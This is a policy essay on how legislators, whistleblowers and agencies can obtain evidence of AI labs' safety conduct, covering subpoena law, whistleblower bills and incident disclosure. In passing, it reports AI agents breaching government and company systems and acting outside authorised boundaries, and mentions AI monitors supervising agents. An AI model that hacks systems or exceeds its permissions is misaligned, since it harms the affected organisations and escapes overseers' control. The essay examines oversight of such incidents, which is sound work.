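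OpenAI told Information Age and others that its review covers around 50 petabytes of data, occupies about 7,000 dedicated chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. A lab that skipped such a review would save that money and have fewer incidents to disclose. Counting disclosed incidents is therefore a poor way to compare labs, since the lab that discloses the most may have searched the hardest.

The public list is also far from complete. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents in which its agents did things nobody had intended, but outsiders can name only a few of those organisations. The other incidents may be trivial, or the organisations involved may prefer to stay out of the news, but outsiders can't judge how serious those incidents were.

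A lab that reports an incident can also end up worse off than one that stays silent. After OpenAI reported the Medicare breach, it had to answer for it before a parliamentary committee, and the Australian government set up a taskforce and began considering whether the company had broken the law. Those are reasonable responses to a breach of a government system, but they might lead another lab to search less for incidents or describe what it finds more vaguely. This is a good argument for making reports compulsory, because a duty on every lab would reduce the disadvantage of being the one that speaks up. OpenAI says it would welcome such a rule in Australia.

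### The Australian hearing

On 6 October, Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence questioned OpenAI in Sydney. The committee has 12 members from the Labor and Liberal parties and the independents. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, declined to appear. A week before the hearing, SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company had apologised and promised to send Kwon.

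Kwon began with another apology. He accepted that the breach should not have happened and that OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

Members also asked why OpenAI hadn't contacted ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon replied that staff had seen a technical problem and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He said that in retrospect they should have done what the committee was suggesting. Apparently nobody at OpenAI had decided beforehand whom to call when an agent got into a foreign government's systems. Kwon's answer is useful because it points to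 this gap in procedure, whereas timelines of the kind OpenAI published in August record what happened but seldom explain why people acted as they did.

Kwon also said that OpenAI would now notify an affected organisation before it fully understood an incident, and that an alarm would sound if a model in training used the internet in ways it wasn't supposed to. He said that the week before, this monitoring had allowed the company to alert the state government of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours. Notification is one of the few lab procedures that outsiders can check without the lab's help, because the organisation that received the warning has its own record of when it arrived, though that record doesn't show when the lab found out about the incident.

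Other answers were harder to test. Kwon said that OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already known, which affected at least five federal and state government sites. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian cases. Both statements may be true, but to check them the committee would need to know which records each lab had kept, what share it had searched and what it had searched for. OpenAI had also searched for signs of an attack to find the first transcripts it gave METR and Redwood, and those turned out to contain less than a third of the attack.

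## Employees as a source of information

Employees often know things that a lab's documents leave out. For example, the staff who search a lab's records for incidents know how much they searched and what they skipped. Or suppose a log shows that a biology test finished on time with a reassuring score. An engineer who worked on the test might add that the team had planned three weeks of testing but got only four days because of a launch date, and that two colleagues asked for a delay and were refused. The log would still be accurate, and an outside tester who repeated the test might well get the same score.

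Employees can also describe how a written procedure works in practice. For example, a lab's incident plan may let anyone stop a dangerous test, but employees may know that the last person who did so got a poor performance review. An auditor who read only the plan would not learn this and would probably approve of the plan.

One employee's account is rarely enough. An engineer who lost an argument may not know what other evidence the decision-makers had, and may misremember events or resent a manager. People's answers can also depend on who is asking. METR suspected this had happened in Anthropic's staff survey.

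Dismissals are especially hard to interpret. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right.

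An employee's account is most useful when it includes specific claims that investigators can check. If an employee says the lab shortened a test to meet a launch date, investigators could check that against calendars, computing records and a second tester's account. A claim that managers don't take safety seriously would be much harder to check.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

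A confidentiality agreement forbids people to reveal non-public information, but a non-disparagement agreement can stop them from criticizing a company even when the facts are public. A former OpenAI employee who had signed one could have risked their equity just by saying that the company's published safety framework was too weak.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

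In July, five senators, including Brian Schatz, asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. Whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's terms discouraged staff from contacting federal authorities. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked the company for copies of its agreements. Altman said publicly that in May the company had voided the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel vested equity, a right he said it had never used.

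The senators got a public commitment, but OpenAI had already made the main change under pressure from the press. OpenAI's confidentiality rules stayed in place, and the company cited its rules on sensitive information as the reason for the firings of October 2026. Other labs could still use similar exit agreements.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing to build AI that could improve itself.

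Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully for the press but voice their fears in private. In posts translated at length in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the risks, and that people at Anthropic understood them but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

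Coxon's evidence was mostly his own experience of what colleagues believed. He did not identify a skipped test or a broken rule. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later. His testimony therefore slightly favoured the company on compliance. However, he had been there for only four months, and someone who works on pretraining may not see how the company decides on a release.

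Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still has equity in OpenAI. The timing is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that his predictions are right.

Two current Anthropic employees supported parts of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight of AI systems, wrote that concern tends to grow with seniority, according to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. These statements corroborate what Coxon said about people's beliefs but don't establish that Anthropic behaved irresponsibly. Hubinger also said he thought the company was trying its best and that current models posed relatively little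 risk.

According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and was not clearly on track to get one. This may be the most useful statement for an overseer, because it comes from a person responsible for the work and reflects badly on his employer. A committee could follow up by asking Anthropic for its research plans and its assessments of them.

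An Anthropic spokesperson replied on 10 September that the company would continue to test its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. The reply did not address Coxon's claim about what executives say in private.

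Senator Ted Cruz, whose committee oversees the Commerce Department, called the posts "highly concerning" and pointed to legislation he was working on. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that, a week after the resignation, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

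Three senators also wrote to OpenAI that week. Hawley asked about the Hugging Face breach, and Chris Van Hollen cited it when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies more information, Scripps News reported. CNA's *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* reported that Blumenthal asked about reports that OpenAI's agents had used public websites to coordinate. All three letters concerned a company that Coxon had left months earlier, and the senators could have written them without his statements. His warning drew attention to AI safety but gave investigators few new facts to pursue.

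Not everyone was persuaded by Coxon's prediction. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that a senior Democrat said Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. An employee who reported a shortened test would be less open to this criticism, because a lawmaker could investigate the test without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

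### What the law protects

American employers can generally dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so employees who speak up need a specific legal protection. Some subjects are covered. For example, employees who report securities fraud to the SEC are protected and may also receive a reward. But no federal law specifically protects lab employees who report a dangerous but legal practice to Congress, a regulator or the press.

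California's SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone at the company with the power to act. The list doesn't include the press. It doesn't name Congress either, so an employee who went to a congressional committee might have to argue that it counts as a federal authority.

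California's AI law limits its whistleblower protections to risk staff, which is a serious weakness. Winshell (2025) attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify, nor might an engineer who saw a colleague skip a test. Employees who don't qualify would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of law.

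The main federal proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in May 2025 with Schatz and four other senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors at any company if they reasonably believed they were reporting one of three things:

- a violation of federal law related to AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology
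- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security

Employees could report to a regulator, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, or a superior. No contract, including a restrictive exit agreement, could waive these rights. An employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if it didn't decide within 180 days, take the employer to a jury trial. An employee who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay and their legal costs.

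The bill also takes its burden of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. The employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This would help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety executive, where the two sides give different reasons for the dismissal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending on 5 November 2026, after Senator Grassley tried to fast-track it by unanimous consent in late September, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for the bill to support it. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress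 begins in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included whistleblower protections in their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, but the draft covered only violations of federal law or regulations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July, they introduced a revised proposal, the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the new proposal gave whistleblowers no avenue to report violations.

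| Law or bill | Whom it protects | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Great American AI Act draft | Employees and contractors | No |
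| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Nobody, on ARI's reading | No |

Grassley's bill would protect the engineer for telling Congress about the shortened biology test if the engineer reasonably believed that the lab was failing to respond to a specific danger. Under the June draft, the engineer would also have needed to believe that cutting the test short broke a federal rule, which few engineers could judge without a lawyer. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would leave the engineer to rely on other laws.

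Later versions could restore the protections. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also displace some state rules, which could reduce the kinds of SB 53 violations that employees can report. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a proposal Trahan summarized in November would let more protective state laws stand.

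Even strong protection from retaliation may not compensate employees for what they lose by speaking out. The double back pay in Grassley's bill could be much less than the equity Kokotajlo risked, and the bill offers no reward for coming forward. Congress could add a reward like the SEC's. But the SEC pays only when a report leads to a financial penalty, so a similar program would do little for someone warning about a danger that involves no lawbreaking.

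### Trade secrets and security

Whistleblowing could also expose training methods valuable to rivals, or test results that would help someone build a weapon. This is a strong objection to letting employees publish whatever they like, but a much weaker one to confidential reports to officials, partly because evidence about procedures often isn't sensitive. For example, an engineer can report that a test lasted four days, and who objected, without revealing the test questions.

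The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend this protection to reports of serious dangers that don't involve a suspected violation.

Grassley's bill leaves the press off its list of recipients, but the list includes all 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill doesn't require them to keep reports confidential. The bill protects only a "lawful act", so a lab might argue that an employee who copied files without permission isn't protected.

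A tighter design would name a few officials with security clearances, give them a secure way to receive documents, and forbid those officials to pass on technical details. But a small office could ignore a report or come under political pressure. The 2024 agreements became a public issue because people spoke to the press, and an employee allowed to report only to one office couldn't do that if the office didn't respond. Congress could reduce this risk by letting employees take the same report to a designated committee if they received no response within, say, 30 days.

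## How Congress can demand answers from a private lab

An employee may tell a member of Congress that a lab cut a safety test short, but confirming this requires the lab's calendars, logs and messages. Most members can only ask for these records, while a committee can subpoena them. In practice, the majority party controls that power.

Congress has seven main tools for getting information out of a company, and a company can legally decline the first five.

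| Tool | Who can use it | What the company must do | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Any member | Nothing | Bad publicity, and perhaps a subpoena later |
| Briefing | Any member can ask, but companies take committees more seriously | Nothing | The same |
| Voluntary document request | Usually a committee or subcommittee chair | Nothing, but it can't destroy records to obstruct an inquiry | The chair may seek a subpoena |
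| Transcribed interview | Committee members and staff | Nobody has to attend, but those who do must tell the truth | The committee may order a deposition, which is under oath |
| Hearing | A committee or subcommittee, usually at the chair's decision | An invited witness can decline | An empty chair, or a subpoena to appear |
| Subpoena | The chair or a committee majority, depending on the committee's rules | Appear or produce the documents, unless it has a valid legal objection | Contempt proceedings |
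| Contempt | The full House or Senate, usually after a committee vote | Comply, or defend the refusal in court | Prosecution, or a court order backed by fines or jail |

A federal law against false statements covers committee investigations, even when a witness is not under oath. It probably doesn't cover replies to letters that members send on their own initiative, so a company takes little legal risk if it answers those badly.

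### Letters and briefings

The House and Senate delegate their investigative power to committees, which issue subpoenas through their chairs or by majority vote. The minority party has neither the chair nor the votes, so it can secure a subpoena only when members of the majority vote with it, which happens occasionally. In July 2025, for example, three Republicans joined Democrats on a House subcommittee in voting to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein.

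In November 2026, the White House used this distinction to tell senior Democrats that their demands were not committee requests, because the Democrats would not become chairs until January, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026). A company can give the same answer to members who do not yet chair a committee.

On 10 August 2026, 29 House Democrats sent OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, a letter with 23 numbered questions about the Hugging Face breach (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They also asked OpenAI to publish its logs by 24 August. Many of the questions were about what the agents had done, but some were about OpenAI's procedures. The members asked who had classified the models under the Preparedness Framework, at what level and on what date, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began. They also asked how many times in the past year a model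 inside the company had acted outside its authorised boundary.

OpenAI replied to the members' August letter on 31 August, a week late. The reply included no logs and little that wasn't already public. It pointed Casar to a conference talk, a blog post and reports that OpenAI and others had published. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September. He listed nine unanswered questions, including the framework classification and the number of unauthorised actions.

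The letter may still be useful because it is a dated record of questions that OpenAI chose not to answer. A Democratic chair could base a subpoena on those questions in January.

On the same day, 23 members sent a similar letter to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asking for the logs of his company's own breaches. In another letter, 19 members urged House Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings with both CEOs. MeriTalk reported soon afterwards that neither CEO had publicly responded. At that point, the only information the members had from Anthropic was what it had disclosed on its own.

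Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, had asked OpenAI for a briefing on 31 July (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were better placed to obtain a subpoena than Casar's group, but in their letter they asked for no documents and set no deadline. Members can learn the technical background quickly from a briefing, but it's a poor way to check a company's conduct because the company picks the speakers and there is often no transcript to compare with later statements.

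### Senator Hawley's inquiry

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, so his requests carried more weight than Casar's. In a letter dated 9 September, he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Axios reported that he also wanted a wide range of documents about the breach and OpenAI's internal policies and procedures.

Hawley also asked for detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind the leaders' decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). These would reveal more than the policies. For example, the messages that on-call staff exchanged on 27 June might explain why they let a hacking test continue.

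Two Democratic senators made requests in the same week. Richard Blumenthal set a deadline of 24 September for answers about earlier containment failures and the restrictions on independent investigators, TechSpot reported. Chris Van Hollen wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to get immediate access to the information needed to assess OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). An advantage of Van Hollen's approach is that agency staff are more likely than Senate staff to understand what they receive. But like Casar, he could not compel OpenAI to agree.

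OpenAI responded to Hawley and Van Hollen with a public statement that it had conducted an extensive investigation and published a detailed report. Hawley had already read that report and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details.

His subcommittee held its hearing, "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", on 30 September, a day before OpenAI's answers were due, so senators couldn't count on having them. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that one witness, METR president Chris Painter, described agents that can finish tasks that would take human experts days. Agents now do so much, so quickly, that people often can't supervise them in detail, and companies use other AI systems to monitor them. Painter urged the government and the labs to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards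 work and what goes wrong.

Painter could say little about who made which decisions at OpenAI, because METR's investigation of the breach had not covered that. Neither Krishnan nor MeriTalk mentions any witness or documents from OpenAI. The senators mostly discussed what the law should be. Hawley wanted AI companies to be liable for harm their agents cause, while his fellow Republicans Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed competition with China. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

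Australia's parliamentary committee learned more about OpenAI's conduct a week later, because a senior OpenAI executive attended and had to answer questions.

### Transcribed interviews

A transcribed interview would probably work better than a hearing for a question such as why a test continued on 27 June. At a hearing, each member typically has about five minutes, and many use the time to make a speech. In an interview, staff can question one person for hours and go through documents line by line. The company's lawyers usually attend, which may make an employee more guarded, but the transcript lets investigators compare witnesses' accounts.

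House Republicans arranged interviews of this kind with Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, and its general counsel for 1 and 2 December 2026, as part of an inquiry into how the company's chips had reached China. Whether a committee takes part depends heavily on its chair. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee kept his committee out of the interviews. Its senior Democrat, Jim Himes, could only object and promise to pursue the matter the following year.

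### What a subpoena can reach

The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress has an implied power to investigate, although the Constitution doesn't mention one. A Senate committee investigating a former attorney general had ordered his brother, a bank president, to testify. When the brother refused, the Senate had him arrested. The Court sided with the Senate, reasoning that Congress can't legislate wisely without information and that some people will provide it only if forced.

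A committee can therefore investigate only subjects on which Congress could pass a law. AI safety qualifies, since members have already introduced bills that would require audits and protect whistleblowers. The subject must also fall within the committee's jurisdiction. A subcommittee on disaster management can reasonably ask how a lab contains agents that might attack a hospital, but it would have a harder time justifying questions about the lab's advertising.

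*Watkins v. United States* (1957) set further limits. John Watkins, a union organiser, told the House Un-American Activities Committee about his own past but refused to answer questions about people he believed had left the Communist Party. The Court overturned his conviction for contempt because the committee had not made clear how these questions related to its inquiry. It also held that Congress has no power to expose people's private affairs for the sake of exposure. A lab could rely on *Watkins* to resist a demand for every message its CEO sent in 2026, but the case would be a weak defence against a request for the approval records of one model.

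A lab that objects to a congressional subpoena usually can't ask a judge to block it in advance. It generally has to refuse to comply and then defend the refusal. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), an organisation sued to stop a Senate subcommittee from obtaining its bank records. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects legislative work from interference by the courts.

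A committee can also seek records from outside the organisation it is investigating, as in *Eastland*. For example, the METR and Redwood investigators have a private version of their report with far more quotations from the agents' reasoning than OpenAI let them publish. Their confidentiality agreement with OpenAI would not excuse them from complying with a subpoena. But if Congress regularly obtained documents this way, labs might admit fewer outsiders or share less with them.

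*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) is the most recent major case, but it would do little for a lab. House committees had subpoenaed President Trump's accountants and banks for his personal financial records. The Court told judges to weigh four things:

- whether Congress could get the information elsewhere
- whether the subpoena was broader than necessary
- how well Congress had shown its legislative purpose
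- how much the subpoena burdened the president

The Court set this stricter test because Congress and the president are rivals, and either might use a dispute over documents to gain power over the other. A request for a private company's records, such as OpenAI's training logs, doesn't raise this problem, so it falls under the general rule that a request must further "a legitimate task of the Congress". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2021) quotes this phrase from *Mazars* in an opinion on oversight of the White House.

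### Trade secrets and privilege

A company can't refuse a congressional subpoena just because the documents contain trade secrets. It can ask the committee to protect them, and committees often agree. They may accept redactions, promise not to publish certain pages, or read the most sensitive files at the office of the company's lawyers. When Sen. Josh Hawley demanded documents from chatbot makers in 2025, he invited them to negotiate a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

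These confidentiality agreements depend heavily on trust, because the Speech or Debate Clause largely protects members who reveal a secret in the course of their legislative work, and a lab could do little about it afterwards. A committee therefore has good reason not to collect secrets it doesn't need. Evidence that someone approved a training run at a certain time has almost no commercial value.

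Labs are likely to fight harder over attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. Committees have traditionally claimed the right to decide whether to respect it, but the Court stated in *Mazars* that people who receive subpoenas have long been understood to keep it. This could matter a great deal after an incident. OpenAI might claim, for example, that the privilege protects the work of the outside advisers who checked its findings on the Hugging Face breach. However, the privilege doesn't cover the facts behind legal advice, so an alert log doesn't become privileged because a lawyer later reads it.

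Individual employees can refuse to answer questions if the answers might incriminate them. Companies have no such right under the Fifth Amendment.

### Who enforces a subpoena

Under 2 U.S.C. 192, wilfully defying a congressional subpoena is a crime punishable by a fine and one to twelve months in jail. Once the full House or Senate has voted for contempt, 2 U.S.C. 194 provides for a referral to the US attorney, "whose duty it shall be" to bring the matter before a grand jury. Despite this wording, the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. It prosecuted Peter Navarro, a former adviser to President Trump, for defying the House committee on the January 6 attack, but declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, whom the House had also referred.

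From January 2027, Democrats in Congress would have to send such referrals to Trump's Justice Department, which might decline to prosecute a lab on good terms with the White House. A conviction would punish the refusal but might not produce the documents.

The Senate has a better option in 28 U.S.C. 1365, which lets it ask a federal court in Washington to order a private company to comply with a subpoena. If the company ignores the court's order, a judge can fine it or jail its executives until it obeys. The Senate's own lawyers bring the case, so the Justice Department can't block it. The House has no equivalent law. It has sued under its general powers, mostly against executive branch officials, but judges have disagreed about whether they can hear such cases. Both chambers also have an inherent power to arrest people who defy them, as the Senate did in *McGrain*, but neither has used it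 since the 1930s.

A Senate subpoena is therefore a more credible threat to a lab than one from the House.

### The Backpage subpoena, 2015 to 2017

The Senate last tested this law on a technology company when it investigated Backpage, a classified-advertising website that hosted ads for sex, some of them involving children. The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed Backpage on 7 July 2015 to find out how it screened these ads, then replaced the subpoena with a narrower one on 1 October. Backpage argued that the First Amendment protected it as a publisher and handed over only some of the material. On 19 November its CEO, Carl Ferrer, failed to appear at a hearing.

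On 17 March 2016 the Senate voted 96–0 to take Ferrer to court. A judge ordered him to comply on 5 August, and the Supreme Court refused to delay the order on 13 September. The subcommittee eventually received more than a million pages. Its January 2017 report found that Backpage had deleted words suggesting that an ad was for sex with a child, and then published the ad. An appeals court later vacated the judge's orders because the dispute was over, which weakens them as precedent.

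Backpage publicly presented its ad screening as a safeguard, but only its internal records showed what staff and software did in practice. A committee investigating a lab's safety procedures would look for the same kind of gap between the company's account and its records.

A similar delay would be a bigger problem in AI. More than 14 months passed between the first subpoena and the Supreme Court's refusal, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than a month after its first warning about the model. A committee could still learn from old records whether a lab follows its rules, but it couldn't rely on a contested subpoena to produce records in time to affect a release.

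Backpage also had no defenders in the Senate. A popular AI company with allies in both parties might not face a unanimous vote. But such a company has more to lose from a public fight with Congress and would probably negotiate sooner. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) reports that Blumenthal, one of the senators who wrote to OpenAI in September, is expected to chair a key Senate investigative panel. He is already the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that pursued Backpage.

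### The executive order on contractors

On 20 November 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that could delay some of these inquiries. The White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026) applies to all federal contractors and subcontractors. They must immediately notify the White House and the contracting agency of any congressional request "respecting the contractors' communications or work with the executive branch". They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's power to keep some government information confidential. If they don't comply, agencies must consider cancelling their contracts or barring them from new ones.

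The order does not define "federal contractor". Mayer Brown reads it as potentially covering any company with a federal contract, however small a part of its business. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A lab that still has one of these or any other federal contract should expect the order to apply. A lab that only lets CAISI test its models is probably not covered, because the order does not expressly extend to cooperative agreements, according to Taft, Stettinius & Hollister's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026).

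Whether the order applies also depends on the subject of the request. OpenAI's internal approvals of its own training runs are neither communications with the government nor work for it, so a request for them should fall outside the order. A request for emails to the White House about Astra would fall inside it. The order also covers requests already pending when Trump signed it. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) adds that "any" request could include a letter from an individual member. Casar had asked whether OpenAI had told any government agency about the breach. OpenAI was not obliged to answer, but if it is a contractor, it may have to report the question to the White House.

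The White House argues that agencies won't share sensitive information with contractors if Congress can get it without the agencies' knowledge. This is partly reasonable, since the government may well have secret test results that a lab shouldn't hand over without asking. Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026) notes that contractors also consulted agencies under earlier administrations, but the threat of penalties is new.

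But the order doesn't change a contractor's duty to obey a valid subpoena, as Holland & Knight point out, and it doesn't protect contractors from contempt charges. Executive privilege belongs to the government, and the court that upheld Navarro's conviction ruled that merely believing the privilege applies does not excuse ignoring Congress. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order is "clearly unconstitutional". IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty' for Sharing Information* (2026) reports that she bases her objections partly on *Watkins*, which recognised Congress's authority to investigate corruption and waste in government departments, and partly on a 1996 ruling that protects contractors' free speech.

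The order may also exceed the authority granted by the procurement law that Trump cites, which lets a president set policies for an economical and efficient purchasing system. Mondaq's *Navigating A New Judicial Landscape* says courts have become more willing to question such orders. Congress could narrow the law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* explains, but Trump could veto the change.

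No court has ruled on the order yet. It also depends on White House guidance that has no deadline and on agencies to impose the new duties on their contractors, according to *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (Moore & Van Allen, 2026). In the meantime, a lab might obey it out of caution. *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the choice as one between an existential risk to the business now and contempt proceedings later, and a company facing that choice has good reason to stall.

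### A request that would test compliance

A committee that asks a lab for its policies will learn what staff are supposed to do. If the committee asks whether staff followed those policies, as Casar's group did about OpenAI's escalation rules, the lab can answer yes. The committee would do better to request records that would look different if staff had not followed them.

The specimen below is addressed to OpenAI and covers May to December 2026. A committee could adapt it for other labs.

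| Records to produce | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. A list, exported from the company's computing records, of all training runs and tool-using tests above a stated size, with start and end times | Staff who compile a list by hand may leave out runs that they wrongly consider safe |
| 2. For 60 of these that committee staff select, the risk classification, the approval, and the time of each | An approval dated after the start shows that the run began without one |
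| 3. Every version of the Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report on GPT-6 Astra that went to the Safety Advisory Group, with the group's advice and the final decision | The versions show what the decision-makers knew and whether anyone softened a finding |
| 4. The edit history of each test cut-off for Astra, and the time staff first saw each score | If a cut-off moved after the score arrived, the company should explain why |
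| 5. All of the most serious alerts about model behaviour, with the times of the alert and of any pause or finding of a false alarm | OpenAI's new procedure allows staff 30 minutes, and these times show whether they meet it |
| 6. Messages among responders on 27 and 28 June about the hacking test they let continue | OpenAI's published account gives no reason for the decision |
| 7. Written staff objections to any run, test, internal use or release, and the replies | A policy may invite objections, but only the replies show how managers treat them |
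| 8. The date employees first used each new model, and the safeguards active on that date | Internal use can start weeks before anything is published |
| 9. A register of incidents in which a model exceeded its permissions, with the dates of the event, its discovery and any notification | Most of these dates are missing from the public record, and the organisations notified can confirm the last one |

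The committee should ask for the original electronic files, because it is easier to backdate a memo than to change its date across several computer systems. A named executive should certify that the search was complete and list anything the company withheld and why. OpenAI should be free, at least at first, to remove the names of staff who objected, so that the request doesn't expose them to retaliation.

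The request excludes model weights, working cyberattacks and laboratory methods. If the reports in item 3 contain such details, committee staff can read those pages at a secure site without taking copies. OpenAI's correspondence with the White House and federal agencies should go in a separate request, so that a dispute over the executive order can't hold up the other records.

Members can ask OpenAI to preserve all these files before January. The request would not be binding, but it would make it harder for the company to claim later that it had deleted chat messages routinely. Once the records arrive, staff can compare most of the times themselves. If an approval came after a run had started, they would know whom to interview and which document to show that person.

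## Continuing oversight through agencies, the GAO and committees

Congress would learn nothing about OpenAI's later training runs from that request, even if the company handed over every record. Committee investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong, and the staff then move on to another subject. To follow the labs from year to year, Congress has to rely on bodies that already have experts or investigative powers. It can fund and direct the federal bodies and ask state investigators to share their findings.

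| Body | What it can demand from a private lab | What Congress can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Nothing; it depends on agreements with labs | Briefings, and reports if Congress requires them |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Written answers and documents, under oath if it wishes | Public reports, and confidential files if a committee asks |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Certain records of government contracts | Audits of agencies, and tests of public products |
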